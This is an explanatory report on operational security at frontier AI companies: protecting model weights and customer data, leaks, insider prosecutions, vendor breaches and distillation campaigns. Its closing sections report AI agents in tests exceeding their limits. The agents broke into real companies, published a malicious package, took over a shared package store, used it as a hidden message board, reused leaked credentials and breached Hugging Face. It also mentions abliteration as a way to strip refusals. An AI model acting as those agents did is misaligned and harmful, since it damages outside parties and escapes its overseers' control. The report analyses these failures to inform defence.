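# Operational security at frontier AI companies: who and what can reach model weights and customer data

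## What is being protected, and from whom?

Operational security is the day-to-day practice of running computer systems so that only the intended people and programs can reach or change them. It covers how a company configures its machines, who may log in to them, how staff monitor them and how they respond when something goes wrong. Frontier AI companies are the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models. Their operational security mainly protects the models' weights and customers' data.

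The US military coined the term "operational security" during the Vietnam War for the practice of working out what an enemy could infer about its plans from clues such as radio traffic or supply orders, and then hiding those clues. People who hunt hackers still use the term that way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a survey of how criminals and spies have used the company's Claude models, calls one extortion group's operational security mixed because a member had exposed the address of their own server and the access tokens of their chat bots. An AI company, by contrast, needs to know who can get at its model, not to hide that it runs one.

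### Model weights

A language model uses a program to combine text, converted into numbers, with billions of other numbers, called weights or parameters, and predict the next piece of text. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little, over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, until the predictions are good. The program is short by comparison, and much of its design is public. Most of what the company paid for is in the weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's involvement.

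Model weights are small for something so expensive. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (TB), which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Developers often use two bytes per parameter, which takes 2 TB. They can also compress the model to half a byte per parameter, or 0.5 TB, with some loss of quality.

The first copies of a model's weights are made in the training cluster, the linked chips on which the model learns. The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights, so that a hardware fault does not erase weeks of work. A long run leaves many checkpoints, and the late ones are nearly as valuable as the finished model. Backups are stored on other machines, often in other buildings, and researchers make variants for experiments.

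Running the model for users, called inference, creates many more copies of the weights because each inference server has to hold them in memory. A server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each has about 1.5 TB of memory, enough for one copy of the trillion-parameter model and some room for the conversations it is handling. A service that needed a thousand such servers would have a thousand copies in memory at once. The thousand is only an illustration, since companies rarely publish the real count. Some of the machines belong to cloud partners. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* mentions partner-hosted deployments of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI still had to bring up to the protections of its own products.

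RAND (2024), the American research institute, advised companies to gather all copies of model weights onto a limited number of monitored systems and to authorise fewer people to access them. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* adds that weights should be kept on secure servers and off local devices such as laptops. Companies can follow this advice fairly easily for stored copies, but it is harder to follow for copies in memory, because a popular model has to run on many machines.

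A company cannot undo the theft of its model weights. It may not notice the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. If it does notice, it can change all its passwords, but that does not disable the stolen copy, which can run on someone else's computer without contacting the developer. By then the thief may have made more copies, and a police raid could not establish that all of them were gone.

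The safeguards are also lost if the weights are stolen. Anthropic can ban the accounts of people it catches misusing Claude because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees. "Open-weight" models, whose weights companies publish for anyone to download, show what happens without such a system. With these models, "those safeguards are gone", says Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Training also teaches a model to refuse some requests, but users can remove those refusals through a process called abliteration. Stolen weights would be no harder to alter than published ones. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version, and a search for the word on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing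 models, brings up more than 8,000 of them.

Hardware requirements and the model's age do limit the damage from a theft. Running a trillion-parameter model at a useful speed takes roughly the eight-chip server described above, which rules out someone with only a laptop, but not a state or a gang with stolen cloud accounts. A stolen model also becomes less valuable to the thief with every new release. But the thief can do a lot of damage before the model is out of date, and that damage won't be undone when newer models replace it.

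### Customer data

Customer data consists of the prompts that users and client firms send to the company, the outputs they get back, the files they upload, their account records, and the logs that contain traces of all this.

People put sensitive information into prompts. Anthropic says that several Chinese AI companies secretly relayed their customers' requests to Claude, and its account of those requests gives a rare view of what customer data contains. According to Anthropic, one engineer pasted in internal code and live credentials (working passwords or keys) from multiple major Chinese companies. Another user's requests exposed live credentials for a Russian government database. The relayed requests also included the full specifications and strategic objectives of a technology company's flagship AI programme. None of these users could have known where their prompts were going, and it's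 a fair guess that customers of American companies are no more careful.

Ordinary criminals, too, look for customer data. Anthropic reports that they typically go straight for the databases once inside a network, then threaten to publish what they find unless the victim pays. If the victim is a software provider, they use the stolen data to reach its clients. One group that breached such a provider then extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations.

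| | Model weights | Customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1 TB for a trillion parameters at one byte each; fixed once training ends | A few kilobytes per exchange; grows every day |
| Number of copies | Many identical ones, mostly in the memory of inference servers | Usually a few of each record, scattered over databases, logs and backups |
| Who needs it daily | Programs that load and run the model; some researchers and engineers | The customer; programs that answer and bill; some support staff and abuse investigators |
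| Harm from a theft | The thief can run the model without safeguards or oversight | Exposure, extortion and further break-ins for the people and firms concerned |

The size row leaves out how much of the weights or customer data a thief has to take, which matters for defence. A thousand-word exchange takes up about six kilobytes as plain text, so a terabyte would hold more than 150 million of them, and a single one can ruin somebody. Half of a model's weights is close to useless, because the calculation needs nearly all of them. A company that watches for big transfers will therefore have a fair chance of catching someone who steals weights, but hardly any chance of catching someone who steals a customer's secrets, which may fit on one page.

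### Theft, tampering and unauthorised use

Theft means that somebody outside the company gets a copy of the weights. Tampering means that somebody changes the weights, or the systems around them, in place. A tampered model might perform worse, or it might behave normally until it receives a phrase that the attacker chose. RAND lists model replication, degraded performance and targeted attacks as the results of stolen or altered weights. Unauthorised use means that a person or program without permission uses the model on the company's own servers, without taking or changing anything.

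Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, makes a similar distinction. It lists preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of Anthropic's models under security. It covers dangerous use under a separate heading, including use inside the company as well as through its products.

Theft, tampering and unauthorised use need to be distinguished because their remedies differ. A company that detects tampering can restore a clean copy of the weights. It can detect tampering by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, and comparing it with the hash of the original, since a change to even one byte gives a different result. Closing the account stops unauthorised use but does not undo what the user has already done. Anthropic describes attackers who stole keys for AI services, the long strings of characters that programs present when sending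 requests to a model, while breaking into other companies. They used one of the keys for roughly three weeks, compromised a French retail chain with its help, and never needed a copy of any model. Restoring a clean copy or closing an account does not remedy theft of the weights, because the company cannot switch off the stolen copy.

News reports often conflate weight theft with distillation. Someone who steals the weights has an exact copy of the model. In distillation, the copier queries a model many times and trains another model on the replies. The new model imitates the original's behaviour, but the original's weights never leave the developer's servers.

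Distillation is a standard and legitimate training method when the model's owner allows it. The campaigns that AI companies complain about use fraudulent accounts. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to a statement it published on 20 November, which the Spanish newspaper OKDiario reported in *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The largest campaign that Anthropic has measured, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak. Anthropic's first disclosure, in February, concerned some 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation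 attacks* (2026), published in October, says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%.

All of these counts, and most of the attributions, come from the companies themselves. Moonshot AI, one of the accused firms, has denied building its models this way. The US government has sided with the companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese firms and refers to billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process and produce) extracted since at least late 2024.

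In a model-distillation campaign that OpenAI stopped in July, the operators reached the model the same way paying customers do. They did not break encryption or get into a database or users' stored conversations, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. A company could secure its weights perfectly and still lose a good part of what its model can do to this kind of copying, so the defence against it lies mostly in screening accounts and requests.

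### Intruders, insiders and agents

Attackers range from amateurs to foreign intelligence services, and RAND sorts them into five classes by skill and resources. Criminal gangs, the most familiar, want money and work fast. In one case Anthropic describes, the attackers went from a stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

State services can take their time and reach a target indirectly. Anthropic also tracked a group whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a team of Russian state hackers. To reach particular travellers, the group broke into at least three companies that operate guest Wi-Fi for hotels. The victims in these cases were not AI developers, but AI developers also have suppliers, and attackers could use a weak one in the same way.

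Anthropic argues that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a good clue to who is behind it, because AI tools now let one person sustain a campaign that a year earlier would have needed many skilled operators. The evidence comes from attackers Anthropic caught using its own product, so it doesn't show how common such attackers are. It does suggest that companies should not assume amateurs can only carry out simple attacks.

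Insiders don't have to break in because they already have legitimate access. An employee may sell that access, give it up under threat, or make a mistake, and all three produce much the same activity on the system. Contractors pose the same problem, with the added complication that they may have access to sensitive systems while another firm hires them, supervises them and manages their computers.

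AI agents, the newest entry on the list, are models that take actions through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, using credentials that they were given or can find. An agent with no plan to steal anything may still exceed its task if a forbidden route leads to the goal and nothing blocks it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a test environment that another company ran. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for testing, which left the environment as the main barrier.

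### Accounts and permissions

Computer systems do not recognise people. They recognise accounts, and an intruder's usual aim is to act through somebody else's.

Suppose a plumber comes to service the boiler in a block of flats. His account is his entry on the building manager's list of approved tradesmen. The photo card he shows the porter is a credential, which is anything that proves an identity, such as a password, a hardware key or a digital certificate. The porter compares the photo with the plumber's face to confirm who he is, which is called authentication. Authorisation, or deciding what someone may do, happens when the porter looks up where the plumber is allowed to go and gives him the key to the boiler room.

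Suppose the building manager gives the plumber a master key to keep. The plumber now has standing access, which is permission that stays on even when he isn't using it. Even if he is honest, a thief who takes the key from his van can open every flat in the building. Under the rule of least privilege, which gives each account only the permissions its task requires, the stolen key would have opened only the boiler room.

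AI companies often give access to programs as well as people. A program's automated account might load weights onto inference servers thousands of times a day. It needs to read the weights of the models it serves, but it doesn't need to change them or see anyone's prompts. If the company grants it only read access to those weights, an intruder who takes over the account might still steal them but could not use it to tamper with the stored weights or browse customer data.

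Authentication alone would not have stopped the attackers with the stolen AI key, because the key was genuine and identified them as the customer. The damage in such a case depends on how much the account is allowed to do and how soon somebody notices unusual activity.

Least privilege is easy to agree with but tedious to maintain, because someone has to know what each task requires and keep up as tasks change. An engineer who needs extra permissions during an overnight outage will usually get them, and afterward nobody remembers to revoke them.

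## How have AI companies lost control of models, code and secrets so far?

The two best-known leaks of language-model weights started with people who had permission to hold them. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files were shared through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta asked websites to take down the copies they hosted, but this didn't remove the copies on people's own machines.

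Meta controlled access to LLaMA mainly through an application form, which let it choose who could download the model. A licence limited what those people could do with it, but no technical barrier stopped an approved researcher from giving the files to someone else. Meta has not publicly named the leaker.

In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model named "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral offered only as an online service. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. He added that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify which recipient leaked a file. A watermark may deter future leaks, but it can't recover files that have already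 leaked. In a comment on the model's page, Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral but did not demand that they remove the files.

Neither leak required hacking or involved a closely guarded model. Meta offered LLaMA's successor to almost anyone a few months later. The leaks show how quickly weights spread once a single recipient breaks a promise not to share them, but they are weak evidence of how well a company protects a model it never hands out.

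### Two prosecutions of insiders

US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, in March 2024. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found him guilty of taking thousands of pages of Google's confidential AI documents for China's benefit, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. The indictment concerned the chips in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of them work together. A competitor couldn't run a Google model with such documents, but they could help it build the computers to train its own.

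Prosecutors said that for about a year, starting in May 2022, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. His job gave him access to confidential files, so a check on who was opening them would not have stopped him. Google lacked an effective check on what he took out, and pasted text is hard to trace because it no longer has the original file's name or labels. The company found the uploads at the end of December 2023. It had just learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up, and it did not search his past network activity until then.

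Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, faces a charge over an audio recorder in one of the company's executive conference rooms. OpenAI employees found it on 30 September 2026 in a USB port on the back of a television, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and the company later determined that somebody had installed it about two days earlier. Leaders used the room to discuss research, product plans and business development, and to brief government officials.

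Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, which only executives and their assistants could book. The room had no camera at the time, though cameras elsewhere in the office recorded him nearby. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room. According to the criminal complaint, it filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left unattended in another room and found his ID, his wallet and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him four days later.

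The complaint also alleges that Alfozan asked an internal OpenAI productivity tool about building addresses, meeting rooms and their calendars, and the places where leaders met outside partners. Reuters also reported that he used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An engineer has little need for that information. Before such tools existed, someone who wanted it would have had to search through calendars and shared folders, and that effort offered some protection. An AI search tool removes the effort, so a company that installs one needs to tighten permissions that it could once leave loose.

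Prosecutors charged Alfozan with trying to use a device to intercept conversations, and the charge is unproven. OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*, so there is no public evidence that anyone heard anything through it. A chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife had submitted prompts about building and concealing such a device. Prosecutors also allege that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyer, William Pernik, has pointed out that they have not charged him with acting as a foreign agent. Pernik calls the allegations out of character and says that the one-way flight to Saudi Arabia that prosecutors mention was already booked.

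While the FBI was still investigating, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The company called the recorder sophisticated, but the complaint describes a thumb-sized circuit board that Amazon sells for $24. OpenAI also says it used its own AI to identify the suspect, though employees came across the device itself behind the television.

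### Messages and code

In early 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about GPT-4, then its newest model. OpenAI said that the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. Any employee's login would have been enough to read those channels. OpenAI has not publicly explained how the hacker got in.

OpenAI told its staff and board about the intrusion in April 2023, but the public did not learn of it until July 2024, through the New York Times and follow-up articles such as Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. According to the Times, OpenAI did not inform the FBI, because executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government and had taken no customer information.

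Hacktron AI, a small security firm in India, got much further in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* explains that the firm's three researchers were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. They started with OpenAI's public forum, which runs on another company's software, Discourse, and used an outdated component for reading image files. The researchers used a specially made image to run their own commands on the forum's server.

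The researchers got from the forum to OpenAI employees' accounts through single sign-on, which lets a person log in once and then use many services. After a login, a website gives the browser a session token, a string of characters that spares the user from logging in again on every page. The researchers took tokens from the forum's server, and a flaw in OpenAI's sign-on system let them use those tokens to impersonate employees on other OpenAI services. They got into employees' accounts on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Those accounts were connected to other applications, including GitHub, where OpenAI stores private code.

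As proof, the researchers opened a pull request in OpenAI's private code repository. A pull request proposes a change to the code, which normally takes effect only when someone accepts it. The researchers therefore showed that they could read the repository and suggest changes, but not that they could alter a running product. They say they stopped there and neither studied nor downloaded the code. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500. Hacktron made the entry public on 18 September.

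How much an intruder could have learned depends on what was in the repository. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, according to the Reuters investigation, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The code's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through it. OpenAI says that its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main one contains no weights. No independent party has published a check of either claim.

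Commentators disagree about how much the AI contributed. CBS News put the model in its headline, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, argues that this was an ordinary failure to install updates and separate logins. A fix for the image component already existed, but its maintainers had not labelled it as a security fix, so it never reached the version the forum was using. People chose the target and found the sign-on flaw. Trent is right about the cause, since an up-to-date component would have blocked this route. Still, the researchers had tried and failed to write the attack with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They succeeded with a version of Claude Opus 5 that had relaxed safeguards for authorised security work, two days after they began looking at the forum. As models improve, companies have less time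 to install a missed update before someone exploits it.

### Suppliers as a way in

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to selected companies and non-profits, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mozilla used it to find and repair more than 270 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a small group was using the model without permission.

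According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, one person in the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's services, and the group guessed the new model's online address from how Anthropic had named earlier models and files. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) describes the members as a handful of users of a channel on the chat service Discord who collected information about unreleased models.

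Guessing an address should not be enough to gain access. If the press accounts are right, either the contractor's account was entitled to use the new model, Mythos Preview, or nobody had set up a check that would refuse it. Least privilege would have required a separate permission for that model, which the contractor would have had only if their work involved it.

Knowledge of Anthropic's naming habits came from an earlier break-in at Mercor, a company that recruits people to judge and correct AI models' answers. Attackers took about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including job candidates' personal details and material belonging to AI developers. They used a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool through which programs send requests to different AI models. Tom's Hardware attributes the tampering with LiteLLM to a group called TeamPCP and the attack on Mercor to another group,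 Lapsus$. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor afterwards.

The stolen Mercor data may have made the guess easier, but companies tend to name things predictably, and the guess would have been useless without the contractor's access. Breached.Company's *Mythos Inside* therefore goes further than the evidence when it treats the data as decisive. Tom's Hardware adds another step to the chain, relaying an allegation that LiteLLM got its security certification from a firm, Delve, that issued false ones. A false certificate might explain why customers trusted LiteLLM, but it is not itself a way to break in.

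Nobody is known to have copied Mythos Preview. The group reportedly asked it only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attention. Such requests would not have triggered a monitoring system that looks for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors' environments and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tom's Hardware suggests the group may also have reached other unreleased models, but this is unconfirmed.

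Suppliers were also the weak point when Cathedral Systems, a security start-up founded by former staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, broke into Anthropic's business systems. Its researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software and failed. They then set AI agents to work, which found a way in within 12 hours through sales and administration programs that Anthropic buys from other companies, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in which employees discussed the company's most advanced models.

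Cathedral reported the flaws through Anthropic's bug bounty programme in early October, and the press had the story by the end of the month. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached some sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records. It said that Cathedral could not reach customers' messages, the models' replies, source code or weights. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and that it ended the access the same day. Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers had confirmed repairs, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

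The companies disagree about almost everything else. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside. Cathedral answers that it kept its access to a minimum, as is usual in the industry. Inc. Russia, which relayed the Washington Post's report on the affair, notes that three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral for security work, so the firm benefits when people worry about break-ins, while Anthropic has the opposite interest. Alex Stamos, the head of security at another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the findings and may offer the most useful judgement. He called the findings serious and said that Anthropic could have done better with its outside software.

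An anonymous Trump administration official concluded that if a new company could do this, Chinese groups would have little difficulty. That seems fair for salary records and Slack messages, but it does not follow for model weights, which Anthropic says were on systems that Cathedral did not reach.

### Publication by mistake

Anthropic also exposed internal material without any intrusion. On 26 March 2026, a wrong setting in its content management system, the software it uses to prepare web pages, left about 3,000 internal files open to the public. Some described the abilities of an unreleased model. On 31 March, the company included the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, in an update it published on npm, a public library from which programmers download software.

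Shazhaev's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026) reports that the second leak revealed Claude Code's full orchestration logic, which decides what to send to the model and which tools to run on its behalf. Digital Applied's *Anthropic Double Breach* (2026) counts 512,000 lines in 1,906 files and attributes both leaks to human error. The firm's page is dated 30 March, a day before the second leak it describes, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

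Competitors could learn from the code how Anthropic gets good results out of its models, and attackers could search it for flaws. The code does not include Claude's weights, which stay on the servers. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to Claude there. The usual protection against such a mistake is a program that checks each package before release against a list of the files that belong in it, and stops if it finds an extra one. The equivalent for web files is to keep them all private until someone deliberately makes them public. Once outsiders had found the material, Anthropic could not get it back. It used copyright notices to try to have copies of the code removed, but handled this so badly that Shazhaev counts the attempt as a third incident.

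### The cases by type of failure

Several of the cases involved more than one failure. Hacktron, for instance, needed both an outdated component and a faulty sign-on system to use anyone's login. Each case appears here under the failure that best explains what the person or group could reach.

| Type of failure | Case | Material reached | Missing or failed check | How it came to light | Still open |
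|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access too broad | LLaMA, 2023 | Weights of a research model | Nothing stopped recipients from sharing the files | Public posting | Who leaked it |
| Access too broad | OpenAI messages, 2023 | Details about GPT-4 | Channels open to the whole company | Press reports a year later | How the hacker got in |
| Access too broad | Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Documents on chips and data-centre software | No effective check on copying out | Google searched his network records | Little: a jury convicted him |
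| Vendor or partner | Mistral's miqu, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | Nothing stopped the customer's employee from sharing them | Public posting | The leaker's name |
| Vendor or partner | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | No effective permission check for that model | Bloomberg's report | Whether the group reached other models |
| Vendor or partner | Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | Slack messages, salaries, some customer contacts | Flaws in purchased software | Anthropic's monitoring and Cathedral's report | How much Cathedral did inside |
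| Configuration error | Anthropic's internal files, March 2026 | About 3,000 files | Files public without anyone's decision | Outsiders found them | Who copied them |
| Configuration error | Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code | No effective check of the package before release | Outsiders found it | Who copied it |
| Stolen login | Hacktron and OpenAI, July 2026 | Employees' accounts and most of the company's code | Sign-on system accepted tokens taken from a forum | Hacktron's report | Outside confirmation that no code left |
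| Physical | Recorder at OpenAI, September 2026 | A confidential meeting room | No camera in the room | Employees found the device | The whole charge; whether it recorded anything |

Only the LLaMA and miqu cases involved copies of weights, which the developers had voluntarily given to outsiders. In most of the other cases, companies lost information about how they build models, what they plan to do next and who works on the models. Such information is valuable in itself and can also help a later thief, as the guess about Mythos Preview's address shows.

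### Thefts that nobody notices

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of current weights from a leading closed developer (one that doesn't publish its weights). This is reassuring only to the extent that the public would have been likely to hear of a theft.

The absence of public reports is strong evidence that no such theft happened only if the public would usually hear of one. Suppose that the chance of a theft over some period was 10%. If the public would hear of nine thefts in ten, hearing of none lowers that chance to about 1%. If the public would hear of only three in ten, hearing of none lowers it only to about 7%. Nobody knows the true figures, but the cases above suggest that many incidents do not become public.

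Hacktron and Cathedral wanted Anthropic, OpenAI and eventually the public to know what they had done. An intelligence service that used the same flaws would have kept quiet and perhaps kept its access. The public record therefore overrepresents friendly intruders relative to hostile ones. Bloomberg's reporters, not Anthropic, revealed the use of Mythos Preview.

Companies also don't always notice security breaches promptly. Ding copied documents for a year, and Google discovered it only months after he had finished. The break-ins that Claude models carried out at three outside companies during tests in 2026 went undetected at first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). A developer that notices a theft may keep it to itself, as OpenAI did with the 2023 intrusion. OpenAI and Anthropic have since been preparing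 to sell shares to the public, which gives them another reason to avoid bad news but also makes a false denial legally dangerous.

The absence of any public sign of a theft is stronger evidence against theft by criminals or pranksters than against theft by a state. A criminal gang would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and would have to prove that it had them. A prankster would post them online, where users might recognise them as they recognised miqu, within days. A state could run a stolen model on its own computers for years without showing it to anybody.

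A company might not detect the theft of its weights even if the thief released the model to the public. If a rival's new model answered very much like Claude, the rival could have stolen Claude's weights or distilled Claude. Investigators could not tell which from the model's behaviour alone, but if they had the rival's weights, they could compare them with Anthropic's number by number.

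## Can an operational security failure cause an AI incident?

In most of the leaks and break-ins described so far, people obtained something that an AI company meant to protect. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed incidents of another kind, in which models under test had attacked, or tried to attack, outsiders' computers. Anthropic attributes its own cases partly to "a failure of operational security". An obvious objection is that a model carried out the attacks, and a better-behaved model would have left those computers alone.

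A failure is a cause of an incident if, without it, the incident would not have happened or would have been smaller. Suppose a farmer leaves a gate open, and a bull gets out and injures a walker. The open gate is a cause, because a closed one would have kept the bull in. The bull's temper is also a cause, because a placid bull would have wandered past. If the farmer takes an hour to notice, the delay is a cause of whatever the bull does in that hour. But if the bull could easily have jumped the fence, the open gate made no difference.

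This test allows an incident to have several causes and doesn't settle who is to blame. But it requires a judgement about something that never happened, which is easier in some cases than others.

### An open test environment

The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July happened in test environments run by Irregular, a security firm that builds hacking tests for AI developers. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a piece of secret text. Claude had internet access during the tests, despite a prompt stating that it had none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies about the set-up.

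In one test, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company and broke into it in four runs, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

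The open environment fairly clearly meets the causal test, because these incidents would probably not have happened in a sealed one. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and didn't have to break out of anything. A more persistent model might have broken out of a sealed environment, but Anthropic reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and found no case in which Claude had crossed the boundary to reach forbidden outside systems.

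Anthropic nevertheless says that its internal security posture "was not a contributing factor". This is true if "posture" means the protection of Anthropic's own network, which the tests never touched, but not if it means operational security as a whole, which also covers configuration and monitoring. Anthropic names several checks, on both its own side and Irregular's, that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Staff could have verified every route to the internet before the tests began, monitored the logs live, or read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact.

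In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) criticised the company for taking roughly three months to notice the earliest incident, which dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar saw no evidence that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that the company had not said whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs, or whether these three incidents were the only ones.

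Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems, and the company did not notice for at least six months, twice as long as the delay Casar complained of. If someone had noticed the break-in at the time and sealed the environments, the three later incidents would probably not have happened. Anthropic identified those three within a day of starting its review, so the evidence was not hard to find once it looked. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

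In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (one in which a model pursues its task in ways its developer does not want). It said this because Claude had described the systems it attacked as part of a simulation. By the end of August, Anthropic blamed both operational security and two alignment problems, which it now calls biased reasoning and recklessness. In this fuller assessment, it also withdrew its earlier claims about what Claude had believed, because they were based only on what Claude had written.

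The main evidence for the new view comes from rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. When Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is consistent with the new view, since both the isolation failure and the model's behavior contributed to the incidents.

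### A shared service at OpenAI

OpenAI's tests ran in sandboxes without a direct internet connection. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, described the environment as "highly isolated". But agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Many sandboxes shared the store and one credential for it, and the store could reach the internet to fetch packages. It therefore connected sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and connected them to the internet.

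The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. Others find such notes and start using the store as a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time an internal team notices the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. |
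| 26 June | Agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gain administrator rights over the store. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the test, and those on call advise that it need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the store. Responders find that agents had taken it over, rebuild it and withdraw the shared credential from new workloads. |
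| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the web, and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected. |
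| 19 July | Agents gain administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster. Another alert leads staff to start shutting down the test. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and, a day later, the public. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

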